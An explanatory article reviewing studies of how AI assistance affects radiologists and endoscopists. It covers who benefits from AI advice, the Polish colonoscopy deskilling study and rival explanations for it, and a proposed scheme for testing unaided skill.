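In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch says possible safeguards include showing the system's confidence in each output, similar to the traffic light that helped doctors with ChatGPT's errors. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, so a hospital could not wait for its junior staff to gain the same protection through experience.

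### Who benefits from an AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. For each of 15 findings, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared each estimate with a reference probability:

benefit = error without AI − error with AI

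The AI's effect on average error varied by radiologist, from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. Without the AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

The researchers used three facts about 136 of the radiologists to try to predict who would benefit from the AI: whether they had more than six years' experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. The group predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the group predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09. The difference was not significant, so these facts did not predict who would benefit. But the radiologists did differ in how they responded to the AI. When the researchers split them by actual benefit, the top half improved by 0.47 points and the bottom half got worse by 0.36.

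Unassisted skill did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI either. Many people expect weaker readers to gain most, and a careless analysis can appear to confirm this. If 100 radiologists who are all 80% accurate each read 20 X-rays alone, some will get 14 right and others 18 by luck. When they read 20 more with an AI that has no effect, both groups will average about 16. The AI will seem to have helped the readers who scored 14 and harmed those who scored 18.

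This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Yu and colleagues avoided it by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false relationship between skill and benefit.

The mammography and chest X-ray results are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the advice was wrong, while Yu and colleagues averaged over all of a real AI's advice, right and wrong. If errors are rare, someone who catches many more of them will have only a slightly better average. Experienced people can also be more accurate without benefiting more from the AI. A radiologist who improves from 80% to 85% gains as much as one who improves from 70% to 75%. Years of service may therefore help a hospital identify who needs protection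 from an AI's mistakes, but they are a poor guide to who should be given the AI.

### Mixed results in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and removes polyps, some of which could turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible polyps on the video as the camera moves. The endoscopist decides whether each mark needs a closer look, and must also find any polyps the system misses.

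In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, a conference report, describes a trial of 1,373 people that grouped endoscopists by how many colonoscopies they had done and counted serrated lesions, growths that are often flat and hard to see. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* grouped endoscopists by how often they found adenomas, a common kind of precancerous polyp.

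| What they found | Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polyp of at least 5 mm (Norway) | 100–1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| | More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| A serrated lesion (conference trial) | 500–4,999 past colonoscopies | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| | 5,000–9,999 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| | 10,000 or more | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| An adenoma (routine practice) | Low detectors | 19.3% | 20.0% |
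| | High detectors | 39.2% | 45.8% |

In the first two studies, less experienced endoscopists benefited from AI but the most experienced did not. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 randomised trial, also reports a benefit for junior endoscopists. But in the third study, the endoscopists who found the fewest adenomas gained almost nothing. This evidence is weak because each group had only two endoscopists, but the finding is plausible. An AI cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows, so someone who examines the bowel carelessly will get less help.

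In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found polyps more often than the experienced group in all three phases, perhaps because they looked more carefully or overestimated polyps' size. Before the AI was introduced, individual detection rates ranged from 22% to 46% among the less experienced and from 12% to 37% among the experienced. Differences between patients may explain some of this variation, but a rule based on job title would have treated the endoscopist with the 12% rate as an expert.

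### Years of service or measured performance

A missed cancer does the same harm whoever missed it. Everyone who makes the final decision should therefore meet the same threshold, and a hospital should vary the conditions under which they work. It could give some people a second reader, for example, or more time. (EASA's draft rules would similarly vary the detail of explanations.)

When someone is new and has no record, years of service are a useful guide to how they will respond to AI advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes an editorial recommending particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists. The mammography results support using years of service as a starting point. Once a hospital has measured how someone responds to right and wrong advice, it should use those measurements instead.

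Problems also differ by career stage. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used polyp-detecting AI. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every mark the AI made. Mid-career endoscopists used the AI as a safety net and learned to ignore false alarms, while most late-career endoscopists found the marks distracting and stopped using the AI. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that testing senior staff only on wrong advice would miss one of their likelier failings, dismissing good advice.

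Measuring an individual's performance takes many cases. Suppose an endoscopist must find adenomas in at least 25% of patients. Over 100 colonoscopies, someone whose true rate is 30% has about a one in nine chance of falling short, and someone whose true rate is 20% has about a one in eight chance of passing. Over 400, each of these chances falls to about one in 100. Hospitals should therefore combine each person's results over time before changing anyone's duties.

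### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

A person who meets a requirement today may not meet it after a year of working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four Polish centres. The centres introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 in a trial that used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI was introduced, to allow for the time endoscopists needed to get used to the system.

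The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

| | Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the drop may have been mostly in less dangerous adenomas.

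Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people come to rely on the AI and concentrate less when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was marking polyps. If endoscopists learn to wait for marks, they may keep waiting when the AI is off.

### What else could explain the fall

The centres became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that fatigue or shorter appointments could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, but thinks a change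 of habit is possible.

Nobody recorded how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so the study cannot show whether they were rushing. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls this an important gap and thinks unmeasured differences between the patients probably remain. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases. Some of the fall in detection may also be regression to the mean, because the drop was largest at the two centres where detection had been highest.

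The result on days with AI is another reason for caution. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had alone a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. Reliance on the AI could explain a decline when it was off, but less obviously a decline when it was on. A heavier workload or a change in the patients would affect results both with and without AI.

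Budzyń and colleagues suggest that these figures may overstate the benefit of AI. In the later period, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but if unaided performance had already fallen, part of that gain was only a recovery. Randomised trials of these systems could overstate the benefit in the same way if endoscopists in the comparison group also used AI on other patients. To check this, researchers would need a comparison group that had never used AI.

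The study has no centres that went without AI throughout, so it cannot separate these explanations. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials. The fall is large enough to justify hospitals starting to measure unaided performance, but the study does not prove that AI caused it.

### Later studies found no lasting decline

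The Norwegian study is the closest to a follow-up. The researchers measured how often endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm before they worked with AI and after it was taken away. Experienced endoscopists found them in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. The rate for less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase was not significant after the analysis allowed for differences between endoscopists.

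Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. If so, the effect may fade once people stop using the system. But if the system failed at a hospital that uses AI every day, its staff would be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%. Some of the less experienced group did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all of them had another year or more of practice, which could have hidden a loss.

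In a three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) put AI in half the rooms of one hospital and compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Endoscopists' unaided detection did not decline during the period when they were also using AI. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they had AI improved at unaided detection, and the others showed no significant change. Like the Norwegian study, this one could have missed a small loss of skill if endoscopists were also improving with practice.

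The matching may not have made the patients equivalent. As *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges, endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The reply attributes this to chance or to unmeasured differences between the groups, which could also have affected the main result. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, adds that the team included developers of such systems. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as affecting "less experienced endoscopists", which is wrong.)

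People who learn with AI from the start may be a separate case. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently, but the study covered only six endoscopists. It does not settle whether beginners can safely depend on a system before they have learned to search without it.

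### Which skills are worth keeping

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues make this case in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They argue that people naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and can turn their attention to other things. An endoscopist might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel and let the AI watch for polyps. They consider the loss of skill unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is unavailable or wrong.

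How much unaided skill a job needs depends partly on whether the work can wait. If an AI for screening mammograms fails for a day, radiologists can read the images the next day, but a colonoscopy is harder to delay once it has begun.

Even when the AI is working, a person needs unaided skill to notice what it misses. If the system fails to mark a polyp, the endoscopist must find it without help, so w for missed polyps is unlikely to be better than unaided detection and may well be worse. A hospital that never expects its AI to stop working therefore still has reason to test people without it.

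### A requirement for keeping the skill

van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. A colonoscopy unit could turn this into a requirement along the following lines. The figures are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Unaided work | One colonoscopy in ten, on days the endoscopist does not choose |
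| Test | 100 video clips with polyps and 100 without, once a year |
| Minimum score | 80 polyps found, with no more than 10 false alarms |
| Largest permitted fall | 10 polyps fewer than the person's own earlier average |
| If someone falls short | Retraining within a month, and no unaided work without a colleague until they pass |
| Retest | New clips of similar difficulty |

The video test is necessary because routine work would take too long to reveal a decline in one endoscopist's detection. Confirming a fall from 28% to 22% would take about 420 unaided colonoscopies (for a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the fall), or more than eight years for someone who did 50 a year. Nineteen endoscopists each working at that rate would together reach 420 in under six months, so a unit can use routine work to monitor the team and video clips to test individuals. However, a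 clip tests only whether someone sees a polyp, not whether they would have pointed the camera at it.

Patients may also be worse off when endoscopists work without AI. A review of 20 randomised trials, cited in the Polish study, found that AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, 100 colonoscopies without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. The difference could be close to zero in other units. At Zhou's hospital in California, a three-month trial found no significant benefit, and the unit stopped using the system.

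Radiologists can practise reading scans unaided while patients still get the benefit of the AI, if they record their own reading before they see the system's. Every scan then adds to their unaided score. That score may be a little too low, because people can search less carefully when they know help is coming. The Polish paper cites a mammography experiment in which detection fell when readers expected AI support. A few sessions without AI would show how large that effect is.

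The requirement needs both a minimum score and a limit on decline. At the Polish centre with the highest detection rate, the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, which would still pass a minimum of 25%. Another centre started at 21.7% and would have failed before it introduced AI. Three of the four centres started below 35%, the American target that Zhou cites.

Any minimum detection rate for real patients also has to allow for their age. In the Polish data, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger patients. An endoscopist with the same skill would therefore find adenomas in about 31% of patients if four in five were 60 or over, and in about 19% if only one in five were.

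Retraining should focus on the skill that has declined. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, suggest regular AI-free sessions for trainees, structured assessments and separate teaching on serrated lesions. The separate teaching is useful because the study's main result did not count serrated lesions, and a unit that tested only adenoma detection could miss a decline in detecting them.

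A hospital that retrains people after a low score should be careful about concluding that the retraining worked. Some of them will only have been unlucky, and would probably score higher next time without retraining. To find out whether the course helps, the hospital could give everyone who falls short a second test before retraining, and compare their results afterward with that one.
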